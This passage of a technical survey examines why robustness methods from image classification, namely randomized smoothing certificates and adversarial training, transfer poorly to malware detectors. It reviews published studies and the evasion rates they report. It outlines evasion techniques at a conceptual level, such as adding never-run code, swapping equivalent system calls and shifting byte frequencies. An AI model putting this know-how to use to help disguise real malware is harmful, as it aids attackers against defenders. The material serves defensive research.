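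The guarantee also concerns the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a working system must estimate that vote from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this gap with a change just inside the radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The system would then often abstain, although the ideal label has not changed. A malware detector built this way would need a rule for files on which it abstains, and letting them through would give attackers another way to evade detection.

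The certificate measures changes only by the l2 norm, and it requires inputs made of quantities to which noise can be added. For programs, researchers have replaced Gaussian noise with other random changes. Huang and colleagues, for example, delete bytes at random.

### Other norms in high dimension

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms. But later results were discouraging for the l-infinity norm, which most work on adversarial training uses.

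An l2 certificate implies only a weak l-infinity certificate. Shifting all *d* entries of an input by ε changes it by ε√d in l2 norm, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d. On ImageNet, a certified l2 radius of 0.5 protects against shifting every colour value by about a third of one brightness level. Protecting against shifts of 8 levels would require an l2 radius of 12.2, more than three times the largest radius possible with σ = 1.00 and 100,000 copies. Even the much smaller CIFAR-10 images would require a radius of 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of those images at a radius of 1.5.

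Different noise does not remove the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied the lp norms, a family that includes l1 and l2 and approaches l-infinity as p grows. For a broad class of noise distributions with p above 2, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks with the number of dimensions at least as fast as

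1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

For l-infinity this is 1/√d, the same rate as the simple conversion from l2. Gaussian noise is therefore close to the best choice within that class, and uniform noise does worse.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) calculated how much noise a fixed radius requires. For l-infinity, the noise variance must grow in proportion to *d* in 99% of the pixels. Since colour values have a fixed range, they conclude that the noise overwhelms the picture once *d* is large enough.

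Higher resolution partly compensates for this. Cohen and colleagues show that when a picture's width and height double, a classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. The defender can then double σ and certify twice the l2 radius. By the conversion above, the l-infinity radius stays the same instead of halving. This works only because neighbouring pixels in a detailed photograph are largely redundant, so averaging them loses little information.

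The limits apply to methods that use only the probability of the winning label. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that no such method can certify useful accuracy at an l-infinity radius of order 1/√d or more. A method that gathers more information about the base classifier might do better. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names one attempt, double sampling, which also collects votes under a second noise distribution, but notes that there has been little work on overcoming the problem.

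## How edits that keep a program working break the assumptions

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing usually assume that an attacker can use any input within some radius of the original and no input outside it. This is roughly true for pictures but not for programs. Many files within a small radius of a malicious file do not run, and many working variants that an attacker can easily produce lie outside it.

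### Programs and their feature vectors

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave a general account of the mismatch. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs, PDF files or pictures. A feature mapping φ turns each object *z* into a vector *x* of numbers, and these vectors lie in the feature space:

φ(z) = x

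In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the feature vector x that makes the classifier label x + δ benign. To infect a computer, the attacker also needs a working file whose vector is x + δ. Finding such a file is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

DREBIN, an Android detector, represents each app as a vector of 1s and 0s that record which text strings the app contains. This mapping has no inverse. Two apps with the same strings have the same vector even if their code differs, and some vectors, such as any with an entry of 0.5, match no app.

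Nobody can turn an image classifier's internal features back into one particular picture either, but every step from the pixels to those features is differentiable, so the gradient shows how to change each pixel. The code that parses a program and counts what it finds has no such gradient. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the search for an evasive program cannot rely on gradients alone. It has to transform real programs and check how their features change.

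### Four conditions for a realistic change

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that an altered object has to satisfy:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain kinds of edits automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered program must still do what the original did. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this relative to a set of tests that both versions must pass with the same results.
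- **Plausibility.** The object should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive clean-up steps that involve no machine learning, such as deleting code that never runs. An earlier Android attack that only added entries to the app's manifest falls short here, because a defender can find and remove permissions that the app never uses.

The table compares a typical attack on an image classifier with the Android attack that Pierazzi and colleagues built.

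| Constraint | Altered picture | Altered Android app |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Any pixel can take any whole value from 0 to 255 | Code from benign apps can be added |
| Preserved semantics | Limit on the norm of the change | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | The same limit on the norm | The added code comes from real apps, and the altered app installs and starts |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Not considered | The change survives the removal of redundant code and unused resources |

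For pictures, a single limit on the norm of an edit preserves both appearance and meaning, because a picture that looks the same also means the same. No single number does this for programs, since a file can look almost identical to the original and fail to start, or look completely different and behave exactly as before.

Requiring identical behaviour is a simplification, because malware authors can also make a program behave quite differently while keeping its purpose. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) gives the example of a ransomware family that switches from encrypting the victim's files directly to encrypting them through code injected into another process.

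### Side-effect features

Edits to a program often change more features than the attacker intended. A newly added function call may need valid parameters and imported libraries, and each of these can add features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as a vector η. The altered program then has the features

x + δ + η

instead of x + δ. Suppose a linear detector like DREBIN flags apps that score above 0.5, and an app scores 0.7. The intended change would lower the score by 0.3, to 0.4. If the side-effect features have a total weight of 0.2, the app scores 0.6 and the detector still flags it.

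Side effects can also help the attacker, because they don't follow any particular direction of the gradient. The same addition may have different side effects in two apps, and in general nobody can calculate their exact influence on the score in advance. Attacks on pictures avoid this problem because each pixel can change independently of the others.

### Inputs of fixed length

A norm measures the difference between two inputs entry by entry, so both have to be lists of numbers of the same length. Computed features such as EMBER's meet this requirement, but raw bytes do not. Huang and colleagues give the example of a file fragment with the four bytes 78, 74, 2D and 00 (in base 16). A norm ball around it would include a copy with 0.09 subtracted from the first byte, but no such byte exists. Allowing only whole numbers would exclude such copies, but it would not fix the underlying problem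 that byte values are labels rather than quantities.

Files also vary in length. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) describes how MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, pads files shorter than 2 MB with a special symbol and cuts longer ones to that length. This makes the inputs equally long but does not keep them aligned. The following example inserts an X into the word DETECTOR, with a dash as padding.

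| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | D | E | T | E | C | T | O | R | – |
| After the insertion | D | E | T | X | E | C | T | O | R |

Every position from the fourth onwards differs, so the Hamming distance, which counts differing positions, is 6. The edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into the other, is 1. In a file of a million random bytes, inserting one byte at the start would change about 996,000 positions, and the rest would match by chance. Real files contain long runs of identical bytes, so fewer positions would change, but the Hamming distance could still be very large.

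Edit distance handles insertions well, which is why Huang and colleagues use it, but it handles rearrangement less well. The parts of a Windows executable can appear in almost any order, and Raff and colleagues explain that functions within the code can also be reordered if the addresses that refer to them are corrected. Moving a block of 100,000 bytes can count as up to 200,000 edits (100,000 deletions and 100,000 insertions), although the program does exactly what it did before.

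### Small changes that reverse an instruction

The assumption that every input in a norm ball deserves the same label fails for machine code, because the smallest possible change to a byte can reverse what an instruction does. The reference page *Jcc—Jump if Condition Is Met* lists the conditional jumps of x86 processors, which most Windows computers use. Byte 0x74 makes the processor jump to another part of the program if a comparison found two values equal. Byte 0x75, one higher, makes it jump if they were not equal. With this one change, a program that should continue only after a successful check would continue only after a failed one.

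On a scale from 0 to 1, these two bytes differ by 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10 images. An l-infinity ball with that usual radius, 8/255, around 0x74 contains 17 byte values. Thirteen of them are conditional jumps, each with a different condition. For a whole file, the ball allows every such byte to take any of these values at the same time, so most of the files in it are probably broken.

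How much this matters depends on whether the original file is malicious or benign. A broken copy of a malicious file is harmless, but flagging it does no damage either. Huang and colleagues note that a certificate that also covers broken files is just stronger than it has to be. The problem may be worse for adversarial training, since a model that learns to resist impossible attacks can lose accuracy on ordinary files. For benign files, assuming that nearby files share the same label can be dangerous. Changing one jump could make a login program accept wrong passwords, and a guarantee that all nearby files keep the label "benign" would then cover a harmful program.

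If the allowed set contains only changes that preserve functionality, however, the label is more stable for programs than for pictures. Malware that behaves exactly as before is still malware, no matter how many bytes have changed, whereas even small changes to a CIFAR-10 image sometimes make its label wrong. The assumption that the label stays constant therefore holds, but only on a set that has little to do with distance from the original program.

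### An allowed set without a cheap projection

Projected gradient descent has to return to the allowed set after every step, which for an l-infinity ball only takes clipping. For programs, *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) defines the allowed changes δ to a file *x* by two conditions:

δ ∈ S(x) and Sem(x) = Sem(x + δ)

S(x) is a discrete set of possible actions, and Sem is what a program does. The definition is precise, but it gives no practical way to find the nearest allowed file. Huang and colleagues say that functionally equivalent files are hard even to specify.

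Pierazzi and colleagues compare side-effect features to a projection. The attacker first finds a promising vector in feature space and then has to move to one that a working program can have. The difference between the two vectors is η. In their illustration, the feasible vectors form two separate regions, and no formula describes the boundaries. The projection may therefore end far from the first vector, and the attack may lose some or all of its effect.

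The allowed set can have gaps even in simple cases. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) discusses replacing a call to one system function with a call to an equivalent one. If two features count the calls to each function, the original program might have the values (1, 0) and the altered program (0, 1). No program has the values halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), because call counts are whole numbers. A norm ball, by contrast, contains every point on the line between any two of its members.

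Researchers can replace the true set with a simpler one. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) let the attacker change only 17 of a Windows file's 2,381 features, and only by increasing them, on the grounds that other changes would damage the file or its behaviour. The allowed changes then form a 17-dimensional box, so clipping works again.

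Pierazzi and colleagues show when such a simplification is safe. They prove that a working evasive program can exist only if there is also a successful attack in feature space under the feature-space constraints. A model that withstands every change those constraints allow therefore withstands every real attack, provided the constraints allow every vector that an attacker's program could have. They can also allow impossible vectors without weakening the guarantee, although this may make the model less accurate. Leaving out possible vectors removes the guarantee, and a small norm ball usually leaves some out.

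A successful attack on a feature vector carries over to real files only if the attacker can produce a program with that vector. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that the attacker can always do this with transformations that can give the features any permitted values. That condition fits images, where each pixel can change freely, much better than it fits programs.

### Gradient steps that lead to no program

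When the input is raw bytes, the gradient that adversarial training relies on doesn't reach it. MalConv looks up eight numbers for each byte value, and Suciu and colleagues point out that this step means the network is not differentiable from end to end. The eight numbers do have a gradient, but only 256 points in that eight-dimensional space correspond to actual bytes, so a step along the gradient almost always ends at a point that matches no byte.

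A valid byte can still produce an invalid file, because neighbouring bytes depend on each other. The gradient doesn't help with decision trees, such as the EMBER baseline, because it is zero almost everywhere. The score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold.

A defender could avoid invalid vectors by attacking real programs during training, but this is slow. Pierazzi and colleagues needed less than 100 seconds to alter most apps and never more than 2,000. Their training set contained 11,673 malicious apps. At 100 seconds each, altering all of them once, one at a time, would take 13.5 days. Adversarial training would have to repeat this many times, because the model changes during training and the attacks must be updated to match. Rullo adds that checking whether an altered program still works often means running it in a sandbox, which takes more time.

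### Noisy copies of a program

Randomized smoothing needs no gradient, but the base classifier must still be able to recognize the random copies. Gaussian noise would leave little of a program to recognize. If someone added noise with σ = 0.25 to a file's bytes and rounded the results, fewer than 1 in 100 bytes would keep their values, except for those at the ends of the range. The file's instructions, addresses and text would all turn into different ones.

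Adding noise to computed features is easier, but features can differ widely in scale. One may be a file size in the millions and another a yes/no entry, so noise that hardly affects the first would overwhelm the second. Rescaling all features to a common range, as Yang and colleagues do, makes the noise numerically comparable, but it does not make equal distances equally hard for an attacker to cover.

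However, the random copies do not have to run for a static detector, which only reads the file. Huang and colleagues observe that such a detector can learn to make weak predictions from incomplete files. Smoothing can therefore work if it replaces Gaussian noise with a change that suits bytes, such as deleting some at random. Detectors that watch a program run cannot use this method, because an incomplete program generally does not run.

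### Does the size of a change matter?

Norm balls also rest on the assumption that large changes are difficult to make or easy to notice. Gimenez and colleagues reject this for malware, where they call the magnitude of a change "insignificant". They contrast malware with a fake email from a bank. An attacker may alter the bank's logo so that a spam filter misses it, but the change must be small because the logo still has to convince the recipient. A malware victim never looks at the file's bytes, so changes to them don't have to be small.

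In their view, attackers are limited by which changes they can make. Freely available tools can add sections to a program automatically, but removing certain imported functions requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have. An attacker may therefore be able to change a million bytes easily in one way but be unable to change a few bytes in another.

The Android experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues supports this position. They attacked DREBIN and a hardened version, Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Attacks on Sec-SVM had to add more features, but attacks on both detectors succeeded on every app that the editing software could process without an error. The altered apps also had similar overall statistics in both cases. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how robust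 Sec-SVM is. Sec-SVM also caught less malware before any attack, detecting 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for DREBIN.

The attacker had full knowledge of each detector. The evidence that the altered apps still worked is limited. The added code never runs, so the original behaviour should be intact, but the only practical check was to install and start each app on an emulator.

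Huang and colleagues had earlier defended a limited form of the opposite position. They argue that edit distance is a reasonable proxy for an attacker's effort when the attack makes many small, local edits in sequence. The distance then grows roughly with the number of rounds, and each round takes time, so the attacker has a reason to stop early. They also found that small edits can defeat many hand-written rules. In a sample of files they scanned with YARA, a widely used rule-based tool, 83% of rule matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Learned classifiers may react differently to such edits than rules do.

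Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks. Two that edit file headers typically changed fewer than 128 bytes, which is within the range their method can certify. The other four typically changed between tens of kilobytes and several megabytes. The researchers acknowledge that some of these arguably fall outside any threat model based on edit distance.

Gimenez and colleagues are right that a larger change does not make malware less useful to the attacker, but "insignificant" is too strong, because size can still cause problems for the attacker indirectly. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier tool broke most of the Android apps it altered, on average after ten or more modifications. They also restricted their own attack to additions that brought at most one new permission each, because early versions requested suspiciously many. These problems depend on the method and on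 what the defender checks, so a better tool can remove them.

Huang and colleagues' argument holds for attacks that change a program one byte or one instruction at a time. It does not hold for attacks that add a large block in one operation, because edit distance counts every byte of the block even though the attacker takes a single step. A certificate for 128 bytes is therefore a guarantee against some published attacks, but not a general measure of the effort an attacker needs.

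### Norm limits in recent malware research

Despite these objections, researchers still test malware defences with norm balls. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, present a defence that lowers the numerical precision of features and examines uncertain files more closely. Their attacker may make any change with

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is "chosen to preserve malware functionality". No value of ε can ensure this. One wrong byte can stop a program from running, whereas a megabyte of unused data at the end of the file may make no difference.

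Their main tests apply gradient attacks to vectors of 2,381 EMBER features. The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 72.3% to 34.4%. But 256 of these features describe how often each byte value occurs, and they cannot change independently because increasing one byte's share reduces the share of others. An attack that changes each feature separately can easily produce a vector that no file has.

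Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also list functionality as a separate requirement and test attacks that must respect the Windows file format. These attacks succeeded 24.9% of the time. The checks cover the file's structure, sections, import table and entropy (a measure of how random its bytes look), but a file can pass all of them and fail to do what the malware was written to do.

Yang and colleagues restrict which features can change and also cap the size of the change, because altering files takes resources and large changes may attract attention. This is more realistic than a norm ball alone, but the cap still needs evidence about how much real attackers can change. Much depends on such choices in their Android experiments, which assume that an attacker can switch on any of 16,978 features and then limit each attack to the 200 or 1,000 most significant ones.

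Training against norm-bounded changes can still help, as it did for a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). But success against altered vectors is not enough to show that a defence will work against real attackers, who can make changes outside the norm ball.

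## Adversarial training on feature vectors that no program produces

The fastest way to use adversarial training against malware is to alter the feature vector without building the program. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that altering the feature vector of a Windows program took 0.002 seconds on average, while altering the program itself took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. Some researchers alter the programs anyway, including Lucas and colleagues, who trained raw-byte detectors on altered executables.

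Researchers call an altered feature vector a realistic adversarial example if it corresponds to a working object, such as a program, and an unrealistic one if it doesn't. Training on unrealistic examples may help a model resist real attacks, or only changes that no attacker could make.

### Features that an attacker can only add

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) worked out an early version for Windows malware. They described each program by 22,761 entries, one for every Windows system function in their data, with a 1 if the program refers to the function and a 0 if it does not. Instead of using a norm ball, they let the attacker turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0, because an extra reference should do no harm, whereas removing one that the program needs would break it. A program with the features (1,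 0, 0) therefore has four allowed versions: (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

With S(x) for the allowed versions of a program *x*, training looks for the parameters θ that minimize

Σ max over x̄ in S(x) of L(θ, x̄, malicious) + Σ L(θ, x, benign)

The sum with the maximum covers the malicious programs in the training data, and the other sum covers the benign ones, which stay unaltered because attackers modify only malicious programs.

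The number of allowed versions doubles with each feature the program lacks, so nobody can try them all. Projected gradient descent can search such a large set, but its small steps lead to values such as 0.7, which mean nothing for a feature that is either present or absent. Al-Dujaili and colleagues ran the search through these in-between values for 50 steps of 0.02 and rounded the result at the end. A fixed threshold of 0.5 always rounds 0.7 to 1, while randomized rounding does so with a probability of 70%. In both cases, they reset every feature present in the original program to 1. They also tested two methods that avoid in-between values by using the gradient to choose whole features to switch on.

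Under three of these four attacks, an ordinary neural network labelled 99.7% of the altered malware as benign. A network trained with randomized rounding mislabelled at most 7.0% under any of the four, and 35.0% under a fifth attack that other researchers had designed. The fifth attack succeeded 99.2% of the time against a network trained with a fixed threshold. Randomized rounding showed the network about four times as many distinct malware vectors as ordinary training did, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues credit the difference in results to this variety.

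Training with randomized rounding gave this protection but raised the share of benign files flagged from 8.2% for the ordinary network to 11.8%, over a hundred times the 0.1% that production systems aim for. Nobody built any of the altered programs, and the rule let the attacker add thousands of functions at once. Still, adversarial training compared well with other defences at the time. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences and found that all except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

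### Cheap training against realistic attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether training on unrealistic examples protects a model against realistic ones. In each of three domains, they trained one model on examples from an unrealistic attack that takes little compute, and another on the same number of examples from a realistic attack. They then tested both models against the realistic attack.

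The Windows malware experiment used a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) with 24,222 features per file. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters the file itself, and a sandbox checks that the result still works. The experiment compared AIMED with projected gradient descent and with MoEvA2, a search method that can respect stated constraints on the features. One such constraint relates the total number of imported functions to the features that name individual imports. All of the AIMED and MoEvA2 examples met the constraints, but none of the projected-gradient examples did. Even so, there was no guarantee that a MoEvA2 vector belonged to a real program.

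The botnet experiments used a neural network and three sets of recorded traffic. The traffic features obey arithmetic rules. For example, the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, enforces these rules, while projected gradient descent does not.

The third domain was text, such as film reviews that a model classifies as positive or negative. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. The other attack, DeepWordBug, which takes less computation, garbles letters and might turn "poorly" into "pKorly".

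The table shows the share of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

| Test data | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
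| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News articles | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |

For Windows malware, training on unrealistic examples barely helped. Training on examples from projected gradient descent gave the 76.83%, while training on MoEvA2 examples gave 75.75% with the constraints and 75.35% without them. Both MoEvA2 results were slightly worse than no adversarial training. Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. For text, unrealistic examples helped a little, but using four times as many still did not match training on realistic ones.

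There is reason for some caution about the perfect scores for botnets. FENCE changes feature vectors within known constraints, so it is realistic in a weaker sense than AIMED, which produces actual files. Some of the botnet detectors were also poor to begin with. On Rbot, the area under the ROC curve was 63.5%, meaning a random piece of botnet traffic scored higher than a random piece of normal traffic only 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The robustness scores are also computed only on botnet traffic, so they do not measure how many false alarms the trained models raise.

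### Direction, distance and the features that change

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks move an example through feature space. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between projected gradient descent and FENCE ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 across the three botnet datasets. The average was only 0.39 between AIMED and each of the malware attacks that take little compute.

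They also divided the distance that an attack moved an example by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified benign sample. For Windows malware, this ratio averaged 0.02 for projected gradient descent and 42.26 for AIMED, so the realistic attack moved files much farther than the distance to the nearest benign one. The botnet attacks had much closer ratios, 0.12 and 0.49 on Neris and 0.06 and 0.09 on Rbot.

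On Windows files, the attacks also changed different features. Projected gradient descent changed nearly every feature a little. MoEvA2 changed almost only the byte frequencies, probably because the constraints on them were easy to satisfy. AIMED changed byte frequencies and many features that describe imported functions. On botnet traffic, both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against one attack protected the model against the other.

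Direction and distance do not fully explain how much protection adversarial training gives. The two text attacks moved examples in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.9) and about equally far, yet training on the one that needs less compute gave far less protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that its examples clustered in a few places, while the synonym attack's examples spread over much more of the space.

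The design of the malware experiment also limits what it can prove. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the researchers ran projected gradient descent on a separate neural network and gave the resulting examples to the forest. They retrained the forest on a fixed set of examples, whereas the botnet network faced new attacks throughout its training. The failure and the success therefore differed in domain, model and training procedure, any of which could have contributed. AIMED was also the only realistic attack on malware, and it supplied both the training examples and the test. The 95.24% is evidence that a detector can learn to recognize a known attack, which is much easier than resisting an unknown one.

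### Holding fixed what the attacker cannot change

Earlier results on malicious PDF files are more hopeful. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) also trained detectors on altered feature vectors, then tested them against EvadeML, an attack on real files. EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF, and a sandbox confirms that the file is still malicious.

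The feature-space attack that they used for training minimizes

f(x) + λ · c(x_M, x)

Here f(x) is the detector's score for the altered vector, which is low for files that look benign, and c is the squared l2 distance from the original malicious vector x_M. The constant λ sets how heavily the formula penalizes large changes. The formula doesn't include what a PDF needs in order to do harm, so the search can remove the feature that records an embedded script, even if the script is what makes the file malicious.

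Tong and colleagues corrected this with conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without destroying the malicious function. They identified these features automatically, finding 8 among the 6,087 in SL2013, a detector that records which structural paths a PDF contains, and 7 among the 961 in its successor, Hidost. They then repeated the training without letting the attack change the conserved features.

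The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files each detector still caught under EvadeML. PDFRate, which uses a file's metadata and content, was tested with numeric features and with yes/no features.

| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space training | Conserved features held fixed | Training on real PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numeric | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
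| PDFRate, yes/no | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Ordinary feature-space training already helped a good deal, and keeping a handful of features fixed closed most of the remaining gap. This is probably because, without those fixed features, the model trains on vectors labeled "malicious" that show no sign of malicious function, and so learns to ignore the best evidence of malice. Keeping the features fixed also reduced the performance loss on unaltered files. Ordinary feature-space training had clearly lowered Hidost's true positive rate at false positive rates below 1%.

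A detector that uses only the conserved features is a poor alternative. The version for SL2013 caught all 100 files attacked with EvadeML, but at a false positive rate of 4% it missed 11% of unaltered malware. Standard statistical methods for selecting features would not have found the conserved ones. When Tong and colleagues used one to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved.

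Models trained on real PDFs from EvadeML were fragile against attacks they had not seen. Against MalGAN, which only adds features, most of them caught no altered malware, while the models trained in feature space with conserved features held fixed caught all of it. Another attack exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction to hide the conserved features. It completely defeated a detector based on those features alone, but the yes/no version of PDFRate trained with them held fixed still caught 98% of the files.

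The tests were small, and Tong and colleagues never turned the MalGAN examples into actual PDFs. PDF detectors with yes/no features are also a favourable case because a single feature often corresponds to one object in the file, whereas in a byte histogram it is hard to tell which values an attacker cannot change.

The results differ from those of the malware experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Constraints on the features did not help there because MoEvA2 mostly changed byte frequencies and left the import features that AIMED changed almost untouched. The training attack therefore has to explore the features that a real attacker would change, as well as exclude impossible vectors.

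### Realistic training examples that protect too narrowly

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, examined the question more systematically on Android. They varied the dataset, the features, the type of model, the size of the allowed change and the share of adversarial examples in training. They tested with two realistic attacks, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, and compared training on these with training on two feature-vector attacks that take little compute, projected gradient descent and JSMA. JSMA tends to produce examples that fool the model less decisively.

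The table gives the robust accuracy of neural networks that use DREBIN's features. The number of features that an attack may change is the same in training and testing.

| Trained on | Features changed, at most | Against PK-Greedy | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 50 | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| JSMA | 50 | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| PK-Greedy | 50 | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| Projected gradient descent | 80 | 26.4% | 29.6% |
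| JSMA | 80 | 36.3% | 50.9% |
| EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0% | 17.7% |

Training on PK-Greedy worked well against PK-Greedy but not at all against EvadeDroid. Training on EvadeDroid worked worse than either of the low-compute methods, even against EvadeDroid itself. This agrees with what Tong and colleagues found for PDFs. A realistic attack explores only the changes its method can make, so a detector trained on it may learn to recognize that method and little else.

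The results depend on both the features and the model. DREBIN's vectors are very long and mostly zeros, so a few thousand realistic examples cover little of the space. Bostani and colleagues also tested RAMDA, a shorter and denser set of features. A linear model trained on EvadeDroid examples reached 31.7% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy with RAMDA features, but only 0.5% with DREBIN's.

Linear models also lost more performance on unaltered apps than neural networks did. Training against projected gradient descent with up to 100 changed features lowered the F1 score of a linear DREBIN model from 86.1% to 72.6%. The F1 score combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For a neural network trained with up to 50 changes, the score rose from 88.9% to 89.7%. Training the linear model on realistic examples from PK-Greedy lowered its F1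 score less, to 85.1%, but its robust accuracy against that attack was then only 9.7%.

Bostani and colleagues conclude, as Dyrmishi and colleagues do, that robustness depends mainly on whether training and attack change the same features. Dyrmishi and colleagues also concluded that if a few unrealistic examples do not help, more of them never will. But Bostani and colleagues found that on Android, neural networks often became more robust as the share of adversarial examples in training rose. Both results can be right, since more examples help only if they cover changes that the real attack uses.

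They also recommend measuring how much of the possible improvement a defence achieves:

(R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v) × 100

where R_v is the robust accuracy in percent before adversarial training and R_h is the robust accuracy after it. For the Windows detector, training on projected-gradient examples achieved 0.58 of a possible 23.75 points, or 2.4%, while training on AIMED achieved 80%. The same formula gives 4.1% for film reviews and 1.5% for news articles after training on garbled words. By this measure, the partial success with text against TextFooler was not clearly better than the failure with malware.

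### Published defences under a stronger attack

Many Android defences have been tested only with attacks poorly suited to yes/no features. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, retested eight detectors, one of them undefended, with an attack built for such features. The attacker knows everything about the detector but changes only feature vectors.

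Four of the defences add a second model to detect attacks. The new attack defeated each of them more than 90% of the time by changing fewer than 10 features, and every time by changing 20. Adversarial training did better when the attacker could make only a few changes. But with no limit, the attack succeeded 99.45% of the time against a detector trained with randomized rounding, the method that had worked best for Al-Dujaili and colleagues.

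The strongest defence was PAD-SMA, which combines adversarial training with a second model. In earlier tests against 15 attacks, its accuracy stayed above 83.45%, even with no limit on changes. The new attack succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than 10 changes, 89.79% with 50 and 94.56% with no limit. PAD-SMA also needed much more computation than the second most robust defence and was less accurate on benign apps.

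Some defences had looked robust partly because rounding to 0s and 1s weakened the attacks used to test them. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only how an older attack, designed for continuous values, converts its results to 0s and 1s. Its success rate against the undefended network rose from 49.45%, the best that the usual rounding methods achieved, to 100%. Against the detector trained with randomized rounding, it rose from 26.10% to 68.36%. Gradient masking can hide weaknesses in an image classifier in a similar way.

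These success rates are for feature vectors, not working apps. They refute the earlier claims of robustness in feature space, but they don't measure how often a real app would evade detection.

### A competition with altered vectors and altered apps

A 2025 competition tested Android detectors in both ways. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the rules and their winning entry in *DeepTrust*. Participants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organizers tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022. Every detector in the two evasion tracks had to keep its false positive rate at or below 1%.

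In the feature-space track, the attacker knows the features, sees the detector's confidence scores and can change up to 100 entries of the vector. In the problem-space track, the attacker alters the app itself and can still change at most 100 features, but knows neither the model nor its features. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught.

| Detector | Unaltered | 25 vector entries changed | 100 vector entries changed | Altered apps |
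|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

A real attack can greatly reduce detection even when the attacker knows very little. DREBIN caught 77.3% of the unaltered malware but only 3.8% of the altered apps. The table also shows that ranking detectors by their results on altered vectors can be misleading. C-PCT, a neural network that learns from apps in chronological order, did worse than Sec-SVM on altered vectors but three times as well on altered apps.

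DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of neural networks until one meets a condition for deciding. The networks differ in the strength of their adversarial training, so an altered vector that fools one may not fool the next. The attack used in training can add features but cannot remove those the app needs. DeepTrust lost less than one percentage point on altered apps.

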